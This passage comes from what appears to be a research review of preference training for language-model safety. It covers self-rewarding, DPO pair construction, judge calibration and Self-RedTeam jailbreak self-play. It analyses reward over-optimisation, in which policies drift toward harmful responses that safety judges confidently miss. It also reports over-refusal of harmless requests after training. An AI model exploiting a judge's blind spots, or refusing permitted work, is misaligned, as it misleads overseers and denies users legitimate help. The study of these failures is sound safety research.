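| Written by a larger open model | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Written by GPT-4o | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from a pool of six small models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
| Human-labelled winner | Human-labelled loser | 26% | 4–41% |
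| Best from a pool of 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

Pairs made only from the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate in all six models. The pattern was similar when Wang and colleagues used harmful prompts from the data that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected. The difference seems specific to safety. When they built pairs in the same ways from ordinary instructions, Wang and colleagues found that each model's average scores on five general tests differed by at most two points.

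Self-generated data was therefore the safer choice here. This does not contradict the warning from van Niekerk and colleagues, because only the responses were self-generated. A separate reward model selected the preferred responses, so the policy's own confidence or judgement did not determine which ones training favoured.

The advantage of training on a model's own responses over the pool of 11 models depends on the measure of harm. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder ASR, computed by searching responses for stock refusal phrases. On that measure, the pool of 11 gave the lowest or joint-lowest ASR for every model. Models trained on their own responses may refuse in less familiar words, which a keyword search would miss. One such model called the request inappropriate for the platform and referred the user to its terms of service.

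Wang and colleagues give no ASR from before preference training, so their results rank the methods but do not show whether any of them made a model more harmful than it had been.

### Pairs that style alone can predict

Wang and colleagues think the mixed pairs failed because a model could learn to tell winners from losers without considering harm. This is the confounding described earlier, with the writing model's style in place of quality. If GPT-4o writes every winner, a model can predict every label by preferring GPT-4o's style. It would predict fewer by preferring the less harmful response, because in some pairs both responses are harmless.

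The training curves fit this explanation. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when the winners came from GPT-4o, but fell slowly when the model itself wrote both responses. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which scores a response by adding up its weighted features, to recognise the winners. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the small model's almost perfectly, but its scores for winners and losers overlapped when the same model had written both.

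Across all models and kinds of pair, the attack success rate was lowest when the classifier could separate winners from losers moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn style from very easy pairs, while very hard pairs contain too little information about safety.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find the features responsible, using the pairs with human-chosen winners, for which ASR was 51 per cent in this test. ASR was 49 per cent when they matched the average length of winners and losers, 60 per cent when they removed stray formatting, and 53 per cent when they kept only pairs that GPT-4 rated as equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance. Removing the three most obvious differences therefore did not solve the problem, and they conclude that subtler features must be involved.

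Wrong labels could also explain much of the result. Under the rule that GPT-4o's response always wins, no one checks whether that response is safer. The small models had already been trained on safety examples, so some of the losing responses were probably refusals, and DPO would have made those refusals less likely. ASR averaged 22 to 28 per cent when a reward model chose winners from a pool, compared with 54 to 57 per cent when the label depended on which model wrote the response. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's responses and the small model's. This variant could help separate the two causes, but their full table of safety results does not include it.

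### Rewarding a model for acting on what it recognises

A developer can avoid fixed pairs by scoring whatever the policy writes during training. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) have the policy score its own responses, as in the self-judging loop, but specifically for harm. They had noticed that models answer many requests that they recognise as harmful. Given 500 disguised harmful requests, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model identified all of them as harmful but resisted only 21 per cent.

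For each response, the model judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is appropriate. Refusing a harmful request counts as appropriate, but refusing a harmless one without good reason does not. A program turns these judgements into a reward between −1 and 1. Training runs for three rounds, with the latest model as the judge in each.

With GPT-4o judging the results, the attack success rate (ASR) on four kinds of jailbreak also used in training fell from 34 per cent to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81 per cent to 0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a set with unfamiliar requests or attack methods, ASR fell from 28 per cent to 0 for Llama and from 51 to 3 per cent for Qwen. The models also refused slightly more of the safe questions in XSTest, with refusals rising from 6 to 10 per cent for Llama and from 2 to 6 per cent for Qwen.

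Ding and colleagues did not test what happens when the model fails to recognise harm, but the result follows from their reward rules. The table shows the rewards when a user makes a harmful request, assuming that the model follows its instructions about appropriateness.

| Model's view of the request | Model's view of a harmful answer | Reward for answering | Reward for refusing | Effect of training |
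|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | +1 | More refusals |
| Harmful | Harmless | −1 | +1 | More refusals |
| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 | None |
| Harmless | Harmless | +0.5 | −0.5 | More harmful answers |

Training makes the model more harmful only if it labels both a harmful request and a harmful answer as harmless. The rewards are smaller in that case, but this gives no protection because GRPO divides them by their spread among the eight responses to each prompt. A choice between +0.5 and −0.5 therefore has the same effect as one between +1 and −1. If the model instead labels a harmless request as harmful, it receives 1 for refusing and −1 for simply answering. This teaches over-refusal and may explain the small rise on XSTest.

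Such mistakes seem to have done little damage in the experiment. Judging by the published figures, Llama failed to recognise 28 per cent of the disguised requests in the main test before training, and Qwen 25 per cent. After training, Llama recognised all of them and Qwen 99 per cent. The models had probably recognised enough similar requests for refusals to spread to the ones they had missed. The judge in training also had more detailed instructions than the one in the test, including an instruction to look for harm hidden inside innocent-looking tasks. Neither advantage would help much with a kind of harm that the model never recognises.

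### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward only approximates what developers want. In reward over-optimisation, a policy's scores keep rising while its true quality gets worse. This can happen even when the judge is right about most responses.

Suppose a model's responses to dangerous requests fall into three groups:

- 70 per cent are harmless, and the judge scores them 0.9.
- 28 per cent are harmful, and the judge scores them 0.1.
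- 2 per cent are harmful in a way that the judge misses, and it scores them 1.0.

The formula for the ideal policy then gives the following results, with stronger optimisation in each lower row.

| β | Average score | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.68 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 17% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 81% |

Moderate training helps because it removes the harm that the judge detects. Stronger training then favours the harmful responses that the judge misses, because they score slightly higher than harmless ones. Someone watching only the score would see steady improvement. If the missed responses had scored 0.9, like the harmless ones, the harmful share would have settled at about 3 per cent. The outcome depends on small differences near the top of the judge's scale, which have almost no effect on its average accuracy.

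Gao, Schulman and Hilton, cited in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), found that over-optimisation follows predictable mathematical patterns when a second reward model stands in for true quality. In practice, developers have only imperfect substitutes for that second model.

### Checking one judge with others

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to make it more deceptive, or a harmless one to make it look dangerous, and the defender responds. An open classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender earns reward for harmless responses and for refusing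 only harmful requests, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used judges other than WildGuard to test whether the safety gains were real.

Liu and colleagues prove that if neither the attacker nor the defender could do better by changing its strategy, the defender would respond safely to every prompt. If some prompt still produced a harmful response, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. However, the proof counts a response as safe if the judge accepts it, so the guarantee does not cover harm that the judge misses. Training also does little to make the attacker look for such harm, because it gets no reward when the judge accepts a harmful response.

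Self-RedTeam made all five models that Liu and colleagues trained much safer on most tests. On the harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 74 to 37 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and from 68 to 21 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. A version of Llama with its safety behaviour removed complied with 99 per cent of these jailbreaks before training and 24 per cent afterwards.

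This is close to the untested case of a model that already tends to respond harmfully. WildGuard's labels reversed much of that tendency because they did not depend on what was familiar to the model. However, the training also reduced the share of harmless but jailbreak-like requests that the model answered, from 99 to 81 per cent.

Liu and colleagues offer three checks on whether the gains came from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes. In one, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, but still used WildGuard in the evaluation. The new model beat the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures, though it should have done worse if the earlier gains had come from quirks of WildGuard.

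Another check used attacks that adapt to the model's responses, judged by GPT-4o or a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark. ASR fell for all three Qwen models under all three attack methods, though sometimes only slightly. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it fell from 22 to 11 per cent under one method and from 76 to 66 per cent under another, which spreads the attack over several turns of conversation.

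The remaining check used four benchmarks that come with their own labels. Liu and colleagues say that Self-RedTeam improved the results on all four, but Llama 3.1 8B's score on one of them, StrongREJECT, fell from 97 to 96 per cent. The labels mark only which prompts are harmful, so a classifier still had to decide whether each response was harmful or a refusal, according to the paper's description. This check is therefore less independent of automated judges than it appears.

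Together, the checks make it unlikely that Self-RedTeam only exploited a quirk of WildGuard. They cannot rule out harm that all of these judges miss, and none involved people reading the responses.

### A well-calibrated judge that errs in one direction

Lee and colleagues looked for this kind of shared error. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial product that answers a fixed yes-or-no question about a response with a probability instead of text. A safety judge of this kind is cheap enough to score every response during training. Developers can accept its verdict when the probability is near 0 or 1 and send uncertain cases to a stronger judge.

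Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 93 per cent, the lowest level at which at least 95 per cent of Jev's confident verdicts were right on 100 human-labelled examples. On 1,609 other human-labelled responses, Jev's expected calibration error was 1.4 points, compared with 4.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6 for WildGuard.

Despite this good calibration, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses as safe, and it never confidently called a harmless response harmful. It was confident about roughly 1,300 responses, so its error rate on these was 2.3 per cent, well within what a judge with over 93 per cent confidence should produce. This is a real example of a systematic labelling error that ECE does not detect, because Jev's probabilities were accurate on average.

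Other classifiers made many of the same mistakes. When each classifier could send the same share of responses to a stronger judge, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of the 30. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent reduced Jev's confident misses from 11.2 to 1.9 per cent of the harmful responses, but sent 63 per cent of all responses to the stronger judge.

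The weakness also remained after Jev was updated. The new version labelled 29 harmful responses as safe with high confidence, and still made no high-confidence errors in the other direction. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 US cents, so developers can easily repeat this check whenever a judge changes.

### How much harm remained after training

Lee and colleagues used Jev to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful. On other prompts, the reward was higher when the model did not refuse. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored responses during training without affecting the reward.

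In the first 50 training steps of the main Llama run, Qwen3Guard classified about 1,030 of every 10,000 responses to harmful prompts as harmful, and Jev had confidently passed 148 of these. In the second half of training, these figures fell to 300 and 54. The harm Jev missed fell by almost two thirds, but its share of all remaining harm rose from 14 to 18 per cent because obvious harm fell faster. By Qwen3Guard's count, missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven.

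The result changed when Lee and colleagues replaced the probabilities with binary rewards in two Llama runs, giving a response 1 if Jev rated it as probably harmless and 0 otherwise. Missed harm rose from 2.4 to 3.9 per cent of responses to harmful prompts in one run and from 2.0 to 3.7 per cent in the other. The attack success rate on HarmBench still fell, from 29 to about 16 per cent, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have approved both models.

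One reason missed harm rose is that yes-or-no rewards contain less information than probabilities. Under yes-or-no rewards, a response with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful earns as much as a clear refusal. In 92 per cent of the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts, every response earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from the group. With probabilities, this happened in 70 to 75 per cent of groups. But the lost information does not fully explain the rise. Under the ideal-policy formula, if missed harm and refusals earn equal rewards, their ratio stays the same. Removing all other harm would then increase missed harm by about a fifth, but it grew by 63 and 87 per cent.

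In these runs, training with the judge's probabilities led to less missed harm than training without them, even though the judge had the same blind spot. This agrees with the finding in Constitutional AI that soft labels work better than hard ones.

Training with the probability reward made the models less helpful, which the safety measures did not show. In a comparison judged by gpt-oss, the trained Llama models' answers to ordinary instructions beat the original model's only 23 and 34 per cent of the time. Adding a reward for helpfulness raised this to 59 and 53 per cent, with ASR on HarmBench at only 2 to 3 per cent. The added reward did not fully restore Qwen's helpfulness, and one of the two Qwen models refused 70 per cent of a set of difficult but harmless requests, up from 18 per cent before training.

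Lee and colleagues also trained Llama with WildGuard as the judge, which bears directly on Self-RedTeam. Missed harm stayed at about 0.2 per cent in both runs when measured with Qwen3Guard. When measured with gpt-oss, it rose from 1.0 to 2.0 per cent in one run and showed a smaller, uncertain rise in the other. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of the 310 late responses behind the first increase as unsafe. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard and Qwen3Guard to check each other, and these runs suggest that such a check could miss a real problem. However, nobody read the responses from these runs, so gpt-oss may have been wrong.

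### What two people found in 200 responses

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which of them is right, so Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. The researchers deliberately included many doubtful cases. When the two labels differed, the one from a designated annotator counted.

Of 60 responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, eight were harmful according to the final labels. Among those that Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe, only 11 per cent were harmful by the final label. The other judges therefore overstated the amount of missed harm by a factor of seven to nine. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, Lee and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard judged safe were harmful.

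In total, Jev confidently passed ten responses that the final labels marked as harmful. GPT-4o mini, which had served as the stronger judge in some of the experiments, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are far more capable, each caught only one, and it was the same response. These models did much better on the responses Jev was uncertain about. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful responses in that group, though it also flagged 26 per cent of the harmless ones.

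The ten missed responses are debatable cases of harm, since none was marked harmful by both annotators. The annotators' agreement over the whole sample was also low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the apparent blind spot may therefore be disagreement about where harm begins. If so, a more accurate judge would not settle the matter until people decided what it should count as harm.

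A second judge can detect errors that only the first makes, resolve many of its uncertain cases and provide a sign that missed harm may be growing. It can also help people choose which responses to read, since Qwen3Guard had flagged eight of the ten as controversial or worse. But two judges may agree because they share a mistake, and someone else has to decide which is right when they disagree. Only an audit against an outside standard can estimate how much harm both have missed, or show that much of what they flagged was harmless.

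Such an audit also has to cover the right runs and stages of training. Lee and colleagues sampled only the end of training, so their labels cannot show whether confirmed harm rose or fell. They also did not audit the runs with yes-or-no rewards or with WildGuard, where harm had increased according to the other judges.

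## Repairing or discarding doubtful comparisons

Finding errors that several judges share requires an outside standard, which for harm usually means human judgment. Some methods try to use fewer human labels, or none, by repairing or discarding doubtful comparisons before training. Some keep only confident labels, while others repeat each comparison, check it against an earlier model, or use a loss that allows for wrong labels. These methods can reduce random error but do little about errors that a model makes confidently every time. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or helpfulness, not harm.

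### Keeping only the confident labels

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, train a reward model on 15 per cent of a dataset's labels and let it label the rest. The reward model gives each response a probability of being good. The first rule accepts a pair for training only if one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs pass, a second rule accepts pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both responses look good or both look bad. The researchers retrain the reward model on the accepted pairs and repeat until neither rule finds enough pairs.

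The table shows how often the reward models picked the better response. The helpfulness models were trained on human labels. The models in the safety rows were trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and tested on the safety part of RewardBench.

| Test and model | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
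| Helpfulness, Llama 2 13B | 59.5% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| Safety, Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
| Safety, Mistral 7B | 59.4% | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| Safety, Llama 2 13B | 66.0% | 66.0% | 68.7% |

Self-labelling recovered most of the benefit of the missing helpfulness labels. The safety results are more mixed, and they come from tests of the reward models, not from the behaviour of trained policies. Huang, Fan and colleagues left out the harmlessness half of their human-labelled data. When they trained policies with PPO, GPT-4 compared the responses on helpfulness alone.

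A small example shows when a confidence filter works. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless response. It is hesitant about 600 pairs and labels 60 per cent of them correctly. It is confident about the other 400 and labels 90 per cent correctly, except in a blind spot, where it always prefers the harmful response. The filter discards the 600 hesitant labels.

| Confident pairs in the blind spot | Labels favouring harm, before the filter | After the filter |
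|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 200 | 46% | 55% |

With no blind spot, most of the errors are among the low-confidence labels, so discarding them helps. With 100 pairs in the blind spot, the remaining labels are slightly more accurate than the full set was before filtering, but the blind spot's share rises from 10 to 25 per cent of the training data and from 27 to 77 per cent of the wrong labels. With 200 such pairs, filtering turns a majority against harm into a majority for it. Under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.1 and 20 per cent of responses harmful at the start, training on all the labels would reduce the harmful share to 5 per cent, while training on the filtered labels would raise it to 65 per cent.

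Huang, Fan and colleagues prove that the reward model improves, assuming that confident labels are right more than half the time. That assumption rules out the last row of the example but not the middle one, where the judge is right on average but wrong throughout its blind spot. A developer can test the assumption only if they have some human labels to hold back.

### Repeating the comparison in both orders

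A judge's choice can depend on which response it reads first. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to remove this bias. Their judges are chat versions of Llama 2, separate from the 7-billion-parameter policy being trained, so the preference labels are not strictly self-generated.

The judge first answers the user's question. It then criticises the two candidate responses, using its own answer for reference, and picks the one that does "the best for humanity". It repeats the comparison several times, with each response appearing first in half of the comparisons, and the response with more votes wins. A program discards the pair if the winner leads by fewer than two votes.

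With a 13-billion-parameter judge, the resulting reward model matched human choices on 80.6 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 73.6 per cent for a version of self-rewarding and 76.8 per cent for a simpler form of AI feedback. Without voting, agreement with GPT-4's harmlessness labels fell from 81.5 to 63.8 per cent. On helpfulness, increasing the number of votes from four to six raised accuracy from 74.5 to 75.9 per cent, and increasing it to eight gave no further improvement. As with majority answers, extra votes cannot correct a mistake that the judge usually makes.

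Swapping the order of two responses reverses any bias towards one position without changing their quality, so comparing the judge's two verdicts reveals the bias. Developers can use this method only for a bias they can identify and reverse. Swapping does not reveal that a judge mistakes dangerous advice for expert advice, because the judge will make the same mistake in either order.

Bao and colleagues also estimate the strength of each preference. They take the average log-probability per token that the judge gives to each response, and use the absolute difference between the two as a margin m:

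loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) − m )

The reward model must now score the winner further above the loser when m is large. But m measures a difference in familiarity, not in quality, and a wrong label can have a large margin too. Adding the margin did not change the reward model's accuracy on harmlessness. On harmlessness prompts, the policy trained with the margin won 27 per cent of comparisons against one trained without it and lost 23 per cent. On helpfulness prompts, it won 24 per cent and lost 35 per cent. Bao and colleagues credit the margin with improving the policy, but these figures don't clearly support that.

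GPT-4 compared the trained policy's responses to harmful requests with those of policies trained by other methods, and the trained policy won more often than it lost. It was still less safe than Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had received more safety training. The paper reports win rates but no attack success rate, so the results don't show whether harmful responses became more or less common than before training.

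### Comparing a model with its previous version

In self-rewarding training, DPO treats every label as certain, even when two responses are equally good and the judge's choice is arbitrary. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between successive versions of the model as a sign that a label is doubtful.

In each round, the current model writes five responses to a prompt. It ranks them by the reward implied by DPO, which is high when the current model gives a response much more probability than the original model did. The previous version ranks the same five. A program then finds the share of response pairs that both versions put in the same order. If they agree on 8 of the 10 possible pairs, the share is 0.8. The average over all prompts is the consistency rate, C, and training uses the best and worst response to each prompt:

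loss = C × DPO(best beats worst) + (1 − C) × DPO(worst beats best)

This loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for the winner equals the consistency rate C, so a rate of 0.8 sets a target of 80 per cent.

The table compares CREAM with ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3. Each figure is the average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and arithmetic.

| Preference rounds | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
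|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

CREAM mainly helps by preventing the later collapse. On the weaker Llama 2, ordinary self-rewarding lowered accuracy from 49.4 to 40.1 per cent in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 50.5. Training with labels from an external reward model, with help from the correct answers, reached 59.4 per cent, so training on the model's own labels missed much of the possible gain. None of these tests measures harm.

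The method also gives every pair the same weight, although Wang and colleagues say that the model learns less from inconsistent pairs. Their algorithm averages consistency over the whole dataset and applies the resulting C to every pair, so a preference that flips every round counts as much as one that never changes. The value of C in the first round is unclear, because the paper gives it as 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in another. At 0.39, the loss would favour the reversed labels.

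### Losses that allow for wrong labels

CREAM's loss is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a label treated as certain with a probability below 1. A developer can also choose a fixed error rate, ε, and give the reversed label that much weight. On average, this has the same effect as flipping a fraction ε of the labels at random. This smoothing brings q, the share of mixed pairs in which the label favours the harmful response, closer to one half, much as the limits on label probabilities did in Constitutional AI.

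A robust DPO loss tries to undo random flips:

loss = [ (1 − ε) × DPO(label as given) − ε × DPO(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

If a fraction ε of the labels really are random flips, the effects of the flips cancel on average, leaving the loss on the correct labels. The correction replaces q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is farther from one half.

The next table shows the results of both losses when ε is 20 per cent, β is 0.1 and 20 per cent of responses are harmful at the start. In the middle column, random flips have raised q from 0.45 to 0.47. In the last column, q is 0.55 because of a recurring error, with no random flips.

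| Loss | Harmful share afterwards, random flips | Harmful share afterwards, recurring error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 7% | 65% |
| Label smoothing | 11% | 45% |
| Robust DPO | 3% | 88% |

The robust loss performs best of the three when its assumption holds and worst when it doesn't. Smoothing is more conservative in both cases, but it doesn't change the direction of training. Choosing between them requires knowing how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are random, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

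Smoothing does more than slow training down. When Wang and colleagues instead reduced the weight of the ordinary DPO loss, the best setting averaged 81.3 per cent accuracy after two rounds, compared with 83.4 per cent for CREAM. The best of several fixed smoothing rates also gave 81.3 per cent. Measuring consistency therefore seems to have helped, at least on questions with correct answers.

### Calibrating before, during or after self-improvement

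If overconfident labels cause some of the damage, a developer might recalibrate the model as it improves itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested when to recalibrate, using Llama 2 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In each round, the model criticised and revised its previous answer.

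Expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose over the rounds. By the fifth round, the models' high-confidence answers were correct less often than at the start. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to reduce ECE, particularly for Llama 2, but did not prevent growing overconfidence.

To recalibrate, the researchers used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent to 81 and 19 per cent. They applied it once before the rounds of revision, once afterwards, or in every round.

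Calibrating after the revisions gave the lowest ECE. In its abstract, the paper describes calibration in every round as the best method, but its results and conclusion support calibrating at the end. For Llama 2, calibrating first or in every round left ECE higher than revising without any calibration. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that each revision changes the model's confidence and so undoes the earlier correction. Accuracy followed a different pattern, and calibrating first steadily improved it for the DeepSeek-based model.

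This result is discouraging for a training loop, because by the time a developer calibrates at the end, the model has already learned from the overconfident labels. Calibration then makes the final model's stated confidence more accurate but doesn't remove whatever behaviour it learned from those labels. Van Niekerk and colleagues hoped that better calibration in one round would improve the labels in the next, and this study offers little support for that. The evidence is indirect, however, because the models revised their answers without training between rounds.

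Temperature scaling also cannot reverse a wrong label, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If a judge gives the harmful response a 95 per cent probability of being better, scaling can lower this to 81 or 51 per cent, but the harmful response still has the higher score.

### Calibration without correct labels

Measuring a judge's calibration about harm requires correct judgements about harm, which a method without harm labels lacks. Changing the definition of calibration does not remove this need. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition for comparisons on which people reasonably disagree. Several reward functions are trained and weighted so that, if 70 per cent of annotators prefer response A to B, functions with 70 per cent of the total weight should prefer A. The target is still a measured share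 of human opinion. If a developer used the model's own votes as the target instead, the reward functions could match them perfectly and reproduce every bias in them.

Halpern and colleagues think people may agree more about safety than about other questions. That would make a human target for harm easier to define, but the comparisons would still need labels. This agreement also has limits, since the two annotators in Lee and colleagues' study often disagreed about harm in doubtful cases.

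Without correct labels, methods rely instead on consistency between response orders, votes or versions of the model. Consistency is less informative when the errors are shared. Suppose two judges each get 70 per cent of comparisons right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58 comparisons in 100, and 84 per cent of those verdicts are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and 70 per cent of their verdicts are right, so their agreement gives no information about which verdicts to trust.

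CREAM comes close to the second case. By its second preference round, the consistency rate had reached 0.92, but the models' accuracy at picking the better response was at most 70 per cent. If two judges are each 70 per cent accurate and agree on 92 per cent of comparisons, they are both wrong on 26 per cent of comparisons and right only 72 per cent of the time when they agree. The calculation is rough, because Wang and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy on different sets of responses, but it suggests that most errors passed the check.

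The overlap arises because each model in CREAM learns from the previous model's labels, which makes their rankings more alike. As consistency rises, CREAM smooths the labels less, and the loss again treats them as nearly certain. If a harmful preference had become stable, smoothing would therefore counteract it less in later rounds than at first.

Wang and colleagues also tried an outside reward model as the second ranker. After one round, average accuracy for Llama 2 was 50.2 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent when the second ranker was an earlier version of the model itself. The choice made almost no difference for Llama 3. An outside ranker is more likely to make different errors from the model, but it relies on external judgement, which self-rewarding was meant to avoid.

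### Using what the model already knows about harm

The lack of harm labels matters less if a model can recognise harm that it fails to avoid, as the helpful-only judge in Constitutional AI and Ding and colleagues' largest Qwen model could. Such a model already has some of the missing knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the labels.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for labels that fit together. They use a pre-trained model, before any tuning into an assistant, and a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM):

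1. A program gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, and the model predicts its label from the others.
3. The program resolves contradictions, such as A beating B while B beats A.
4. It keeps the new label if the whole set now scores higher, and occasionally if it doesn't.

The score is

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

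where α sets the balance between the two terms. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from the rest. The rule against contradictions is there to exclude trivial solutions, such as giving every example the same label. The search can also return to earlier labels and correct them.

Wen and colleagues applied this to comparisons of which response is more helpful and harmless. With Llama 3 70B, training on the model's labels worked better than training on labels from single human annotators, as judged by the majority view of four people. They then had the pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

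This is the best evidence here that labels chosen without human supervision can improve safety. But the safety score came from Claude Opus 4's reward model, not from people or a count of harmful responses. Kutasov and colleagues later found that a reward model at Anthropic incorrectly scored some of Claude's harmful actions, so an automated score may fail to reveal a weakness that related models share.

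Wen and colleagues also show where the method fails. They built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem always mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The correct labels followed a coherent rule, but ICM did no better than guessing because the model's judgements of poems did not depend on whether they mentioned the sun. In their terms, the concept was not "salient" to the model.

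The same limit applies to harm. If the model's idea of a harmless response leaves out some kind of danger, labels that ignore that danger can still be predictable and consistent. Suppose a model regards confident dosage advice as helpful even when the dose is unsafe. Labels that always favour such advice are consistent with each other, so ICM would tend to keep them. Coherence also does not determine whether the labels favour the safer response, because labels that always favoured the more harmful one could be predictable too. The wording of the task and the model's understanding of it have to rule that out.

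*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps to explain where the outside information comes from. It treats coherence as a way to choose among policies when there are only a few supervised labels, preferring those that are simplest to describe under the pre-trained model. It calls this process semi-supervised when viewed as part of the full training pipeline. Its guarantee is tightest for pre-trained models because they are the best available approximation of the process that generated their data.

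On this account, the pre-training text replaces the missing labels. A pre-trained judge therefore has an advantage over a policy that has been through several rounds of self-training, because faults introduced in those rounds cannot affect the judge's labels. Misconceptions and prejudices that are common in the pre-training text can still affect them.
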